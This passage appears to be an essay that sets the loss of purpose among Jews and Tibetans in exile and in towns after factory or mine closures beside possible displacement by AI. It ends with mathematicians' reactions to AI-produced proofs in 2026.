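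Yudka complains about the loss of collective authorship. He thinks Jews helped to cause it, because they expected the Messiah to bring them home and did nothing to get there themselves. In *The Sermon*, as translated in Partisan Review (1956), he marvels that shrewd, practical men could believe this for two thousand years. He suspects that they also slightly doubted the Messiah would come in their lifetimes, and that this doubt suited them. By the end he wonders whether Zionism, the movement for a Jewish state, is the opposite of Judaism. Hazaz may not have agreed with him. Yudka is himself a product of the exile he wants to forget, and he gropes for a Russian phrase when he can't find the Hebrew.

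In *Power and Powerlessness in Jewish History* (1986), the American historian David Biale argues that the passivity of Jews in exile is a myth, and that they understood politics well and had real power. His publisher, Penguin Random House, summarizes his view as being that Jews were never as powerless as memories of the Holocaust suggest, nor as powerful as the state of Israel might imply. Good evidence supports his argument. Jewish communities taxed and judged their members and bargained with kings, who found them useful as traders, craftsmen and lenders. The historian Ismar Schorsch similarly regards their apparent passivity in the Middle Ages as a deliberate policy of cooperating with whoever was in charge.

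But the rulers could take this power back. Tikvah points out that the more a ruler's protection benefited Jews, the more power the ruler had over them. Yerushalmi found that the alliance also made the ruler's other subjects hate them, and in Lisbon in 1506 a mob massacred Jews whom the king had forced to become Christians. Biale and Yudka can both be largely right, because they are talking about different decisions. A medieval community could decide how to teach its children and whom to appoint as a judge, but it often had no say in whether it could stay in the country.

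Simon Dubnow, a Russian Jewish historian, thought exile had made the Jews a more advanced nation. He ranked nations that depended on land and armies lowest and those held together by culture highest. He argued that a people without a state or territory to protect it develops "forces of inner defense". He wanted Jews to run their own secular communities wherever they lived. Yiddish gives his view some support, since more than ten million people used it by 1939 without a state to promote it. But inner defences could preserve a culture only while its members were alive, and in 1941 the Nazis and their collaborators killed Dubnow and most of the other Jews in Riga.

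Half a century later, the Talmud scholar Daniel Boyarin and the anthropologist Jonathan Boyarin made a moral case for exile in *Diaspora* (1993). They point out that most Jews already lived outside Judea by choice before 70 CE, so exile was not simply a punishment inflicted by Rome. They also argue that the early rabbis generally preferred a foreign ruler who left their religion alone to a Jewish one who interfered with it. In their view, a people's fierce attachment to its own ways is harmless and even valuable while it is a minority, but becomes dangerous once it rules over others. The rabbis avoided this danger by giving up political power until God restored it. The Boyarins would like Israel to do something similar by ceasing to be a specifically Jewish state and treating all its peoples equally.

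The Boyarins' best example is Muslim Spain, where a scholar could be a leading Jewish thinker and take full part in the surrounding culture. They admit they are generalising from times when Jews were fairly free from persecution (Posen Library's *Diaspora*). This is a serious limitation, because a people without power can't ensure that such times last. Many Zionists think the Holocaust settled the matter. The Boyarins could reply that a state brings its own violence, and that Palestinians have suffered much of it. These arguments are partly about whether a people should rule itself, which is a different question from whether it can live meaningfully without self-rule. A lot of history supports Dubnow and the Boyarins on the second question.

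In *Jewish Memory between Exile and History* (2007), the Israeli historian Amnon Raz-Krakotzkin objects to the idea that Jews were ever outside history. He argues that this idea assumes history was making progress and that the Jews alone had missed it, which is what medieval Christians believed. Most Jews before modern times thought the whole world was in exile, broken and waiting for God to repair it, and they had no wish to join in history as it was. If Raz-Krakotzkin is right, Yudka's complaint would have puzzled Yudka's ancestors. Losing collective authorship may have hurt them less because they didn't think their lives were for making history.

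### Tibetans since 1959

Chinese troops entered Tibet in 1950. In March 1959, during an uprising in the capital, Lhasa, the Dalai Lama fled to India, and tens of thousands of Tibetans followed. He was their most revered religious teacher and the head of their government. India gave the exiles land for settlements and let them set up an administration at Dharamshala, in the Himalayan foothills. They have voted for representatives since 1960, and in 2011 the Dalai Lama handed his remaining political powers to an elected leader, Lobsang Sangay. The administration has a legislature, a judiciary and departments for health, education and religion, but no country recognises it as Tibet's government.

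Monks re-established Tibet's great monasteries in southern India, where they teach the same texts and hold the same debates. The exiles' schools teach Tibetan language and history as well as the subjects pupils need for Indian examinations. Unlike the Māori and Hawaiian language nests, these schools opened while almost every parent still spoke Tibetan.

Psychologists who surveyed Tibetan refugees soon after they reached Dharamshala found surprisingly little distress, even though many had been imprisoned or tortured. The refugees relied heavily on religious practice to cope, which fits the idea that a living tradition protects people. But they had also just reached safety, and many were looking forward to seeing the Dalai Lama. People who manage to cross the Himalayas on foot may be unusually resilient to begin with, and questionnaires designed for Western patients may miss the ways Tibetans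 express suffering.

The settlements are now losing people. Very few Tibetans have escaped since China tightened its control after protests in 2008, families are smaller, and many young people leave for Indian cities, North America or Europe. They usually leave for work or citizenship, not because they have stopped feeling Tibetan. But it is harder to find enough pupils for schools and novices for monasteries when families are scattered across Toronto or New York.

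The exiles also face a dispute over who will succeed the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists believe he will be reborn and that senior monks can find the child. In July 2025, days before he turned 90, he confirmed there would be another Dalai Lama and said only the trust he had founded could recognise his successor. China says its government must approve the choice. It overrode the Dalai Lama in 1995, when he recognised a six-year-old boy in Tibet as the Panchen Lama, another of the religion's highest figures. The Chinese authorities took the boy away and installed another, and the first boy has not appeared in public since.

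By late 2026 neither side had given way. Sangay, now out of office, said in October that a successor chosen by the Dalai Lama's office and monks would be "the real one" and China's "a fake one" (EconoTimes' *Sangay Rejects Beijing’s Claim to Choose the Dalai Lama’s Successor* (2026)). A report described in IANS's *China's ‘waiting game' on Dalai Lama succession could intensify resistance* (2026) claims that China refuses to negotiate because it expects to control the succession once the Dalai Lama dies. India, where most of the exiles live, has not revealed its position, according to Bhutia's *Why India Will Play A Crucial Role In Coming Fight*. Singh's *The Reckoning Deferred* (2026) argues that other governments will soon have to choose too, and that their choice may amount to a position on Tibet's political status, which they have so far avoided taking.

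Exiled Tibetans will probably reject a Dalai Lama whom China appoints. But their own candidate will be a small child, and they may have to wait nearly twenty years before that child is old enough to lead them. The elected government should make that wait easier than it would have been before 2011.

### What they could take with them

Both peoples relied on practices they could carry to a new country. Ten Jewish men could hold a full service in any room, and Tibetan monks could debate the same texts in southern India as they had in Tibet. The Crow could not have taken the buffalo hunt to another continent, even if they had all left together.

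Jews and Tibetans also had authorities whose standing did not depend on holding territory, but rabbinic authority was harder to attack. Any man who knew the law well enough could teach it, so no king could end that authority by capturing one rabbi. Tibetans have thousands of learned monks, but for more than sixty years they have looked to the Dalai Lama to hold the exiles together.

Jews and Tibetans in exile both expected to go home. Their hope was more definite than the one Lear attributes to Plenty Coups, since they could name the place and describe what they would do there. The rabbis gave no date and discouraged people from trying to hurry the Messiah, so a century of hardship did not prove them wrong. Tibetans hope for a political change that people now alive might see, and it is too early to know how well that hope would survive another century without that change. Both hopes are religious,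 so neither case answers Taylor's question about whether people can sustain such a hope without faith.

Internal self-rule may have mattered as much as hope. From the late eighteenth century, European states began to offer Jews citizenship and to abolish their separate courts and councils. Yerushalmi thinks that Jewish collective memory has decayed over the past two hundred years because the shared beliefs and institutions that sustained it broke down. The timing suggests that self-rule had kept them intact. But Jews could also enter universities and professions that had excluded them, and many stopped believing for reasons unrelated to the courts. Hostile neighbours had probably helped to preserve Jewish separateness by making it hard to leave the community without converting.

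As with the revivals, this list is drawn from peoples who survived. Some peoples who disappeared under Roman rule may also have had sacred texts, learned men and a hope of return. Jews who converted or married out over the centuries mostly disappear from the Jewish record, so we can't tell from it how many found that the tradition gave them too little to live for.

Jews in exile and Tibetans in India also kept the power to decide together what to teach their children, how to worship and what counted as living well, even though foreigners decided where they could live and what they paid in tax. We therefore can't learn from their experience what happens to people who lose that power too. Most Tibetans never left Tibet, where the Chinese government controls the schools and supervises the monasteries. Their situation is closer to that, but independent researchers can't freely go there to ask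 them about it.

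## Factory and mining towns after the work left

When a factory closes, its workers keep their language, their religion and their vote, so they lose much less than the Crow or the Tibetans did. But where one employer dominates a town, many people lose their livelihood and their most respected role at once. These losses are also better documented than the despair among the Crow, which we know about mostly from old people's memories. Researchers have studied factory towns using questionnaires, stopwatch measurements and death certificates.

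### A village with nothing to do

The 1,500 people of Marienthal, a village near Vienna, lived off a textile mill until it closed in 1929. About two years later, a team of psychologists arrived to find out what long-term unemployment does to a whole community. They gave out clothes, which got them into about a hundred homes, and ran a sewing class and a medical service so that none of them would appear to be a mere observer. Lazarsfeld admits to some tricks in *An unemployed village* (1932). Women could stay in the sewing class only if they kept household accounts. If the team suspected a mother of making her family's meals sound worse than they were, a doctor accused her of ill-treating her children so that she would defend her housekeeping.

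Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel (1933) found in *Marienthal* that people read less despite having so much free time. Library loans fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by 60 per cent between 1927 and 1930, despite a special low price for the unemployed, while those to a lighter paper that cost more than twice as much fell by only 27 per cent. Some of these losses may have come before the mill closed. People also wrote more anonymous letters accusing neighbours of working while on unemployment relief, and most of the accusations were false.

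The researchers secretly watched from a window as 100 people walked down the main street around noon. Of the 68 men, 39 stopped at least three times, compared with 3 of the 32 women. Among 50 people timed walking some distance without stopping, 10 of the 17 women walked at three miles an hour, but only 7 of the 33 men did. Of 100 men, 88 were not wearing a watch, though some may have sold theirs. When the researchers asked men to write down what they had done hour by hour, one 33-year-old wrote of part of his morning, "In the meantime midday comes around."

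Jahoda and colleagues say that men looking back on this free time could recall nothing worth mentioning, which sounds a lot like Plenty Coups's "nothing happened". Fading memory can't explain the Marienthal men's answers, because they were describing the present, while Plenty Coups was speaking some forty years after the events.

Hunger is a more serious alternative explanation. Half of the village's suppers were just coffee and a little bread, and hungry people move slowly whether or not they have lost their purpose. But the women lived in the same hungry households and walked faster. Many of them had also lost factory jobs, and some missed the work, but they still had homes to run. This suggests that having something to do mattered even when people were short of food.

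Lazarsfeld sorted the villagers into three groups. The "unbroken", 14 per cent, still made plans and had an average of 34 schillings a month. The "resigned", 47 per cent, had 30 schillings, and the "broken", 39 per cent, who had given up, had 23. Almost all of them had depended on the same lost mill, so the money they had left probably also affected how well they coped, though energetic people may have found more ways to earn a little. About 60 people, probably among the most energetic, had already left the village.

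The researchers' politics may have influenced what they saw. Clavey (2019) places the study within the Marxism of interwar Austria, whose followers highly valued workers' reading and political debate. Someone with other values might have taken a more favourable view of an evening at the Workers' Club when the unemployed swapped tall stories, including one about a successful cross between a bustard and a goat. But many Marxists expected hardship to make workers rebel, and the researchers deserve credit for reporting that they found apathy instead.

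### Guaranteed jobs in the same town

Jahoda returned to Marienthal in late 1933 and concluded that only work of some kind could overcome the residents' resignation. She later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, a recognised place in society and regular activity.

Between October 2020 and March 2024, the public employment service of Lower Austria tested a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. It offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least a year, or nine months for the first participants. Some joined ordinary firms with a wage subsidy, but most worked for a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, looked after public gardens or helped elderly residents. People could refuse the job without losing their benefits, but nobody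 who received an offer after the preparatory training did.

Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, helped design the trial. They paired 62 unemployed people who were similar in age, education, health and work history, and chance decided which member of each pair started first. The second group started four months later. In February 2021, when only the first group had started work, both groups answered a survey. These are some of the results, on scales from 0 to 1 where higher is better:

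| Outcome | Already in the programme | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Structure of the day | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Freedom from depression | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The first three differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the last four could easily be. The results only partly support Jahoda's theory, although Kasy and Lehner present them as confirming it. Recognition improved, as she would have predicted, but the evidence for purpose and for the structure of the day is weak. Among the benefits she listed, including money, the largest improvement was in financial strain. The first group's average income was also about €390 a month (44 per cent) higher, so we can't tell how much of the gain in wellbeing came from the work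 and how much from the pay.

The trial may have missed some benefits, because only 43 people answered most of the questions. People still waiting for a job also knew one was coming, and they already seemed to feel better than unemployed people in similar towns. The gains largely lasted into 2022. AMS Niederösterreich (2026), the employment service's report on the trial, puts the net cost at €102 per person a month.

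Participants' accounts suggest that the kind of job matters. For *Marienthal.reversed*, Quinz and Flecker (2023) interviewed participants over time and found that most had more structure, activity and company. They also felt more valued and more part of a common effort, but less so if they couldn't see how their work was useful. A French scheme described in *Schauplatz Marienthal* (Quinz, 2026) tries to avoid this problem. A local committee that includes unemployed people first works out what the area needs, and the scheme then creates jobs to meet those needs.

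### Deaths of despair

In 2015 the Princeton economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that the death rate among white Americans aged 45 to 54 had risen by 34 per 100,000 between 1999 and 2013, after falling for decades. Rates in other rich countries kept falling. Among those with no more than a high-school education, the rate rose by 134 per 100,000, while among those with a university degree it fell. The less educated group had shrunk and so probably contained a larger share of people with other disadvantages, which may exaggerate the contrast. Much of the rise came from suicide, drug overdoses and alcohol-related liver disease, which Case and Deaton called "deaths of despair". Among Americans of all ages and races, they counted about 65,000 such deaths in 1995 and 158,000 in 2017.

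In their 2020 book, Case and Deaton argue that the loss of good jobs gradually undid the rest of working-class life. A man without a degree could no longer expect a steady job with rising pay, so he was less likely to marry and more likely to live apart from his children. Unions, which had given workers a voice at the factory and a place to meet after work, declined with the factories. Fewer people went to church. Case and Deaton also blame the cost of health insurance, which makes low-paid workers expensive to employ. They think the loss of meaning, dignity and family life caused more despair than the loss of income did.

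If they are right, Taylor's picture of modern people with many loosely connected roles to fall back on fits a professor or a violinist better than a steelworker. A steelworker's marriage, friendships and standing in the town may all have depended on the mill.

Mining regions show the same pattern. Appalachia includes much of America's coal country, and in 2017 the combined death rate from these causes among people aged 15 to 64 was 45 per cent higher there than in the rest of the United States (Meit, Heffernan and Tanenbaum, 2019, *Investigating the impact of the diseases of despair in Appalachia*). This comparison can't show that lost mining jobs were the reason, because mining injures many people and doctors in the coalfields prescribed a great many opioid painkillers.

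The national figures have improved recently. Panchal's *3 Things to Know About Substance Use and Suicide Mortality* (2026) uses a slightly broader definition that includes all deaths directly due to alcohol. On that definition, the rate rose from 34.6 per 100,000 in 2014 to 59.6 in 2021, then fell to 47.7 in 2024, when 170,449 people died of these causes. Overdose deaths kept falling, from 81,313 in 2024 to 69,973 in 2025, according to provisional federal figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Overdose Deaths Drop 14% as Cartel Drug Threat Endures* (2026). Jennings's *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (2026) reports that they fell 12 per cent nationally in the year to March 2026 but rose in 430 counties.

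### Imports, car plants and robots

Places that lose jobs often had other problems beforehand, so the best evidence comes from job losses with a cause outside the town. In 2000 Congress made the low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent; before that, they had to be renewed every year. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott compared counties by how exposed their industries were to the resulting competition. More exposed counties lost more factory jobs and had larger increases in deaths from suicide and overdoses, especially among white men. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that import competition also reduced marriage among young adults, which supports one link in Case and Deaton's account. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions to the Overdose Epidemic* describes studies of this type as relatively high-quality evidence that losing work increases overdose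 deaths.

Car plant closures are more sudden, and workers often don't see them coming. Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, compared 29 manufacturing counties near a plant that closed with 83 near plants that stayed open. Before the closures, opioid deaths followed similar trends in both groups. Five years afterwards, the increase in the death rate among adults under 66 was 8.6 per 100,000 greater in the counties near a closed plant. That difference is about 70 per cent of the other counties' rate of 12 per 100,000. (The paper reports 85 per cent, which doesn't match these figures.) The true difference could plausibly be from 2.6 to 14.6 per 100,000, partly because the closures affected only ten local labour markets.

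The result is more convincing because the increase was much smaller, and may have been due to chance, in nearby counties where few people worked in manufacturing. There was also no sign that healthy people had moved away and left the sick behind.

White men aged 18 to 34 had the largest increase in overdose deaths, 20.1 per 100,000, against 12.8 for white men aged 35 to 65. Many of the younger men can't have worked at the plant for long, if at all. They may have lost a job they expected to get rather than one they had. In Greenland too, suicide rose most among people too young to have lived the old life. But the younger men's extra deaths came more from heroin and other illegal opioids than from prescription drugs, so the pattern may partly reflect which drugs each age group used.

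Robots are a closer parallel to AI than imports or plant closures, because the factory keeps producing with fewer people. "Death by Robots?", a 2022 study by Rourke O'Brien and two of his co-authors on the car-plant study, examined the spread of industrial robots between 1993 and 2007. To separate the effect of robots from local troubles, they used the growth of robots in the same industries in Europe to predict how many each American area would get. Each extra robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and nearly four more per 100,000 women of that age. Suicides rose among middle-aged men, as did overdose deaths among men of all working ages. Evidence on the wellbeing of workers who have lost jobs to AI is still too thin to compare with these results.

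### Was it the drugs?

The economist Christopher Ruhm argues that drug deaths in the United States rose mainly because dangerous drugs became cheap and easy to get. Comparing counties between 1999 and 2015, he found that these deaths rose more where the economy had declined. But economic decline accounted for less than a tenth of the rise, and other differences between the counties could explain even that.

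The history of the drugs supports him. The painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1996. Heroin spread after OxyContin's maker made the pills harder to abuse in 2010, and fentanyl, which is far stronger, followed. Deaths increased with each change. State prescribing rules also created a good natural experiment. Five states, including New York and Illinois, required doctors to use special triplicate forms to prescribe such painkillers, and the manufacturer marketed OxyContin less there. Abby Alpert and colleagues found that overdose deaths then grew much more slowly in those states, although New York and Illinois had lost many factory jobs.

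The recent fall in overdose deaths supports the same conclusion. According to SHADAC's *U.S. Overdose Death Rate Dropped Nearly 30% in Two Years*, fewer fentanyl deaths account for most of the drop between 2022 and 2024. The old factories did not reopen in those two years, and the unions were not rebuilt. Trust for America's Health's *Combined Deaths from Alcohol, Drugs and Suicide Declined by 16% in 2024* (2026) reports that the overdose death rate fell by 26 per cent in 2024, but the rate for alcohol fell by only 4 per cent and the rate for suicide by 3 per cent. If despair had lifted, we would expect the other two to fall faster. Suicide is a better measure of despair than overdoses because many overdoses are accidents.

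Lehman, in *Are "Deaths of Despair" Really Caused by Despair?*, cites a working paper that tested the psychological part of the theory. The paper found that worsening mental health, acting through these three causes of death, explained only 2 to 6 per cent of the changes in white mortality. But survey questions about mental health may not capture everything Case and Deaton mean by despair.

Other rich countries also lost factories and mines but had fewer of these deaths. Britain closed most of its coal mines in the decade after the miners' strike of 1984–85. Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill found that many former miners ended up on sickness benefits instead of being counted as unemployed. These men lost their work and much of their standing, but the state paid them an income and their doctors did not prescribe opioids as freely as American doctors did. Case and Deaton accept this contrast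 but argue that losing work is so deadly in the United States because the safety net is weak and the health system is bad. Scotland is a partial exception, since it lost much of its heavy industry and now has one of the highest rates of drug deaths in Europe.

The drug explanation is also incomplete. It doesn't account well for the rise in suicide and alcohol deaths, and these deaths began to rise in the early 1990s, before OxyContin. Tyler Giles, Daniel Hungerman and Tamar Oostrom point out that church attendance among middle-aged white Americans had already fallen by then. They also found that deaths rose after states gave people an alternative to church by repealing laws that kept shops closed on Sundays. This suggests that some of the decline in churchgoing was a separate cause of these deaths and not a result of lost jobs. That counts against Case and Deaton's order of events, but it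 supports their broader idea that people need institutions that give life meaning. However, people who stopped going to church also lost company, which may have contributed to these deaths as much as the loss of meaning did.

The two sides disagree less about the numbers than they seem to. O'Brien's team attributed about 12 per cent of the rise in working-age overdose deaths to robots, close to Ruhm's estimate for economic decline in general. The 112 counties in the car-plant study contained only 2.7 per cent of American adults of working age, so a closure can be a disaster for a town without much affecting the national death rate. The most likely explanation is that lost work made some people more likely to take drugs, and the supply of drugs largely determined how many of them died.

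### The people the first account left out

Case and Deaton's 2015 paper compared white Americans with black and Hispanic Americans, but not with Native Americans. In 2023 Joseph Friedman, Helena Hansen and Joseph Gone pointed out in *The Lancet* that midlife death rates from these causes had been higher among Native Americans than among white Americans all along. Axios' *Deaths of despair now highest among Black and Indigenous Americans* (2024) reports a later study in which Friedman found that the rate among black Americans had caught up with the rate among white Americans. By Panchal's figures, the rate for all ages in 2024 was 130.1 per 100,000 among Native Americans and 53.7 among white Americans. The true gap may be larger, since death certificates sometimes record Native Americans as white.

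This omission matters because the original account was about a group that had recently lost its advantages. White workers had expected to do better than their parents, and Case and Deaton thought disappointment was part of what killed them. Native Americans died in the same ways at higher rates more than a century after losing most of their land, so recent disappointment can't explain all such deaths. Long-term poverty, poor health care and the childhood adversity that the boarding schools left behind could also cause them.

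The theory fits black Americans less well. Many lost factory jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, earlier than most white workers, but until the 2010s black Americans had a much lower rate of these deaths in midlife than white Americans. Case and Deaton reply that black communities had already been through their own crisis by then, with crack cocaine and broken families. But the combined rate of these deaths rose by 43 per cent among black Americans between 2018 and 2024, and by 2 per cent among white Americans. The spread of fentanyl explains the timing of this increase much better than job losses forty years earlier do.

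### Lost income and lost purpose

A worker who loses a job usually loses income and a role together, so most of these studies can't separate the effects of the two. A few others come closer to separating them.

Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter followed long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1980s. In the first year afterwards, their death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected, and twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 per cent higher. Death rates tended to rise most among the men who lost the most earnings. This suggests that money was a large part of the problem, as it was in Marienthal. It also fits the evidence from the Cherokee payments, which improved children's mental health without giving anyone a job. But the men whose earnings fell furthest may also have ended up in the least respected jobs, so loss of status may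 explain some of the pattern.

The best evidence that work provides purpose as well as income comes from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had lost their homes and were mostly not allowed to work. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly gave some of them simple paid work for two months, gave others about the same amount of money without work, and gave a third group very little money. The work improved people's mental wellbeing considerably, while the money alone did not. About two-thirds of the workers were later willing to work another week without pay. The study was short, and a camp where people have almost nothing to do is an extreme setting. But the study could compare paid work with the same income without work, which the Marienthal trial could not.

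Part of the harm of unemployment may also come from failing to do what others expect. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a long-running German survey to study unemployed people who reached retirement. Their income and daily activities hardly changed, but they became more satisfied with their lives. They were no longer expected to work, and as retirees they were seen as having earned their rest. Younger people in a town whose factory has closed can't easily get the same relief, because few people would regard a healthy 35-year-old as retired.

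## How far the cases carry over to displacement by AI

A steelworker who loses a job can sometimes move to a town where the mills are still running, or train for work that machines can't do. If AI systems took over most work, both options might disappear. Several writers have compared displacement by AI with what happened to colonised peoples rather than with factory closures, though they disagree about whether the comparison should worry us.

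### Merit and counting coups

The editors of The Point, an American magazine of ideas, draw on Lear's account of the Crow to compare merit with counting coups. Modern people judge who deserves honour by merit, much as the Crow judged it by brave deeds. Language models make it easy to pass off a machine's work as one's own. Children who grow up with machines available for every task may come to see doing a task themselves as a hobby, like using a typewriter. The editors think that authenticity, expertise and deliberation are at risk in the same way. For example, if all that matters about a love letter is whether it works, nobody can explain why the sender should have written it personally.

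The editors also think AI could be worse than what the Crow went through. The Crow lost a set of concepts but kept the intellect, imagination and practical reasoning with which people make new ones. Some technologists look forward to merging people with machines, and in that vision, the editors write, "humanity itself is the primitive tribe" that must be sacrificed. The editors doubt that even Plenty Coups's kind of hope would be enough in the worst case. They want people to act now to protect places for reading, writing and arguing without AI, instead of hoping that something like our concepts will reappear later.

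The argument about merit conflates two problems, which are telling whether a person did the work and caring whether they did. A closed-book exam solves the first. Chess offers some evidence on the second, since people still admire grandmasters and despise players who secretly consult a program, even though computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. However, nobody ever needed a chess player to win, whereas we honour surgeons partly because patients need them. If a machine operated more safely, a surgeon who insisted on operating by hand would deserve blame. So the concept of merit might survive in games but lose much of its use at work, which would be a serious loss.

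Kulveit and colleagues make a milder comparison. In one of their scenarios, human culture flourishes as never before but becomes marginal, because AI systems produce and select most of what people read, watch and hear. They compare this to the Indigenous cultures of North America today. Artists have better tools than their ancestors, and nations are in closer touch with one another, but Indigenous cultures have little influence within the states where they exist. They call this outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", though it would leave people much less able to steer their culture away from harmful fashions and ideologies.

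This fits the Māori revival quite well, since the number of Māori speakers is growing and the revival depends on whichever government is in office. But it describes only where Indigenous cultures are now and leaves out the hunger, boarding schools and suicides that came before, so a reader could come away thinking that marginal peoples do fairly well.

### Grief for a world that might be better

Other writers expect to lose something even if AI goes well. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman (2025), a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that a world in which machines did all the necessary work could be much better than ours. In his view, a discovery matters mainly for what it brings about, so it would be no tragedy if machines made them all. Helping others is good in itself, but it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it left nobody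 to rescue. People could still love their families, and they could take up what he calls artificial projects, such as running a marathon, whose difficulty they choose for its own sake.

Even so, Lederman writes that this future would mean "the death of my culture, the end of my way of life". He compares this loss to one in Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife grew up. Its dialects have separate words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried or made into porridge, but young people no longer speak the dialects, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. Old people grieve for this without wanting to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. He thinks his own grief is of this kind. He was brought up to produce knowledge, and he would not know how to be proud of a life spent learning what machines had already found out.

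The valley resembles a comfortable future more closely than the Crow case does, since nobody conquered it and most people's lives improved. But its young people could move into Italian city life, another human culture that still needed them.

Lederman also quotes two heads of AI companies who find such comparisons reassuring. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought our lives meaningless without hunting. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects that future jobs will look fake to us, as ours would to a subsistence farmer, but will satisfy the people who do them. Lederman agrees that the next generation will know how to live in the new world. The historical cases give little support for this. In Greenland, suicide rose most among people who had never lived by hunting. Drinking and abuse in their childhood homes probably explain much of that rise, but it still gives us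 reason to doubt that children adapt easily just because they don't remember the old life. Comparing hunters with office workers also leaves out the generations in between.

Nikola Jurkovic expects a future either much worse or much better than Lederman does. In *Mourning a life without AI* (2025), he writes that AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years. But he sees some chance of a utopia lasting billions of years, so on average he expects a better life than he would have had without AI. He mourns anyway, because he had hoped to raise a family in a world like this one, and a simulated family would not be the same. One reader replied that such mourning makes sense only before the change, when people can see what they will lose but not what they will gain. The AI researcher Katja Grace feels similar distress. She thinks even if humanity survives, much of what she likes about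 the world may end or be badly disrupted, including writing, taking pride in skills and being of use to friends.

These writers all do intellectual work and care deeply about it, so they may be poor guides to how most people would feel. A retired reader told Lederman that films, video games and books were enough without any deeper meaning. The German evidence that unemployed people became happier at retirement age also suggests that people can be content without work, but it is unclear whether anyone would think that a 25-year-old who had never been needed had earned a rest.

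### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians are already reacting to being overtaken by AI. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the grief and anger that followed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems. Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told some 150 people at Berkeley that the students among them might graduate into a profession that no longer existed. The audience was angry and asked more questions after every slide.

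On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The announcement was four pages long, and the proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

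Between these two events, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies treat solving problems as the goal, when it was only ever a sign that people had understood something new. In the past, mathematicians spent years simplifying a great proof until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that if machines produce results faster than anyone can absorb them, this "human transmission chain" will break. More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, but Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign and published his reasons.

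Mathematicians are a useful case because most of the usual confounders are missing. They are not hungry or ill, and most of them still have their salaries. They stand to lose a role that earned respect. But it has been only three months, nobody seems to have measured how they are coping, and those who write publicly about their grief are not a random sample.

### Which of their concepts still apply?

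The concept of a proof still applies, and a computer can now check a proof more reliably than a referee can. The idea of being the first to prove something is less secure. A student who dreamed in 2025 of proving the Riemann hypothesis can no longer do that, just as nobody after Roald Amundsen could be first to the South Pole. Lederman makes this comparison and adds that Amundsen himself soon turned to aircraft. But other problems remain open, and a mathematician who works on one and is beaten by a machine has still tried and failed, which a Crow warrior on the reservation could not do. Mathematicians are more like hunters in the last years of the herds, who still knew what a hunt was but found less and less to hunt.

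The medallists want to save understanding. Etingof and Gerovitch's *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) describes what this might involve. They want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", in which standing depends on priority and lists of publications, and to value deep understanding, judgment and the care of a shared body of knowledge. Departments would judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examinations than by their papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford similarly argues that we should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics but not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

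This resembles the change Lear attributes to Plenty Coups, from a courage tied to the battlefield to one that people could practise on a reservation. It may work, because when a student explains a theorem at a blackboard, the others in the room can tell whether the student understands it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), mathematicians at their world congress in July were already discussing what they valued about the work. It would therefore be a little unfair to say that they have discovered their love of understanding only now that machines prove the theorems, although the medallists did win their medals largely by proving them. But machines may soon explain theorems better than people do, and then people would no longer rely on each other's understanding.

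What counts as understanding has also changed before. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the accepted classification of the "finite simple groups" takes up thousands of pages, which no single mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of people to interpret what AI produces, as they do with this classification.

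Mathematicians are also arguing about authorship. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's announcement in September immediately set off a controversy over it. The medallists complain that AI solutions are often announced too hastily to cite others' earlier work, which raises serious questions about attribution and plagiarism. People who argue over credit still agree that it matters who deserves it, so the concept of authorship has hardly become unintelligible.

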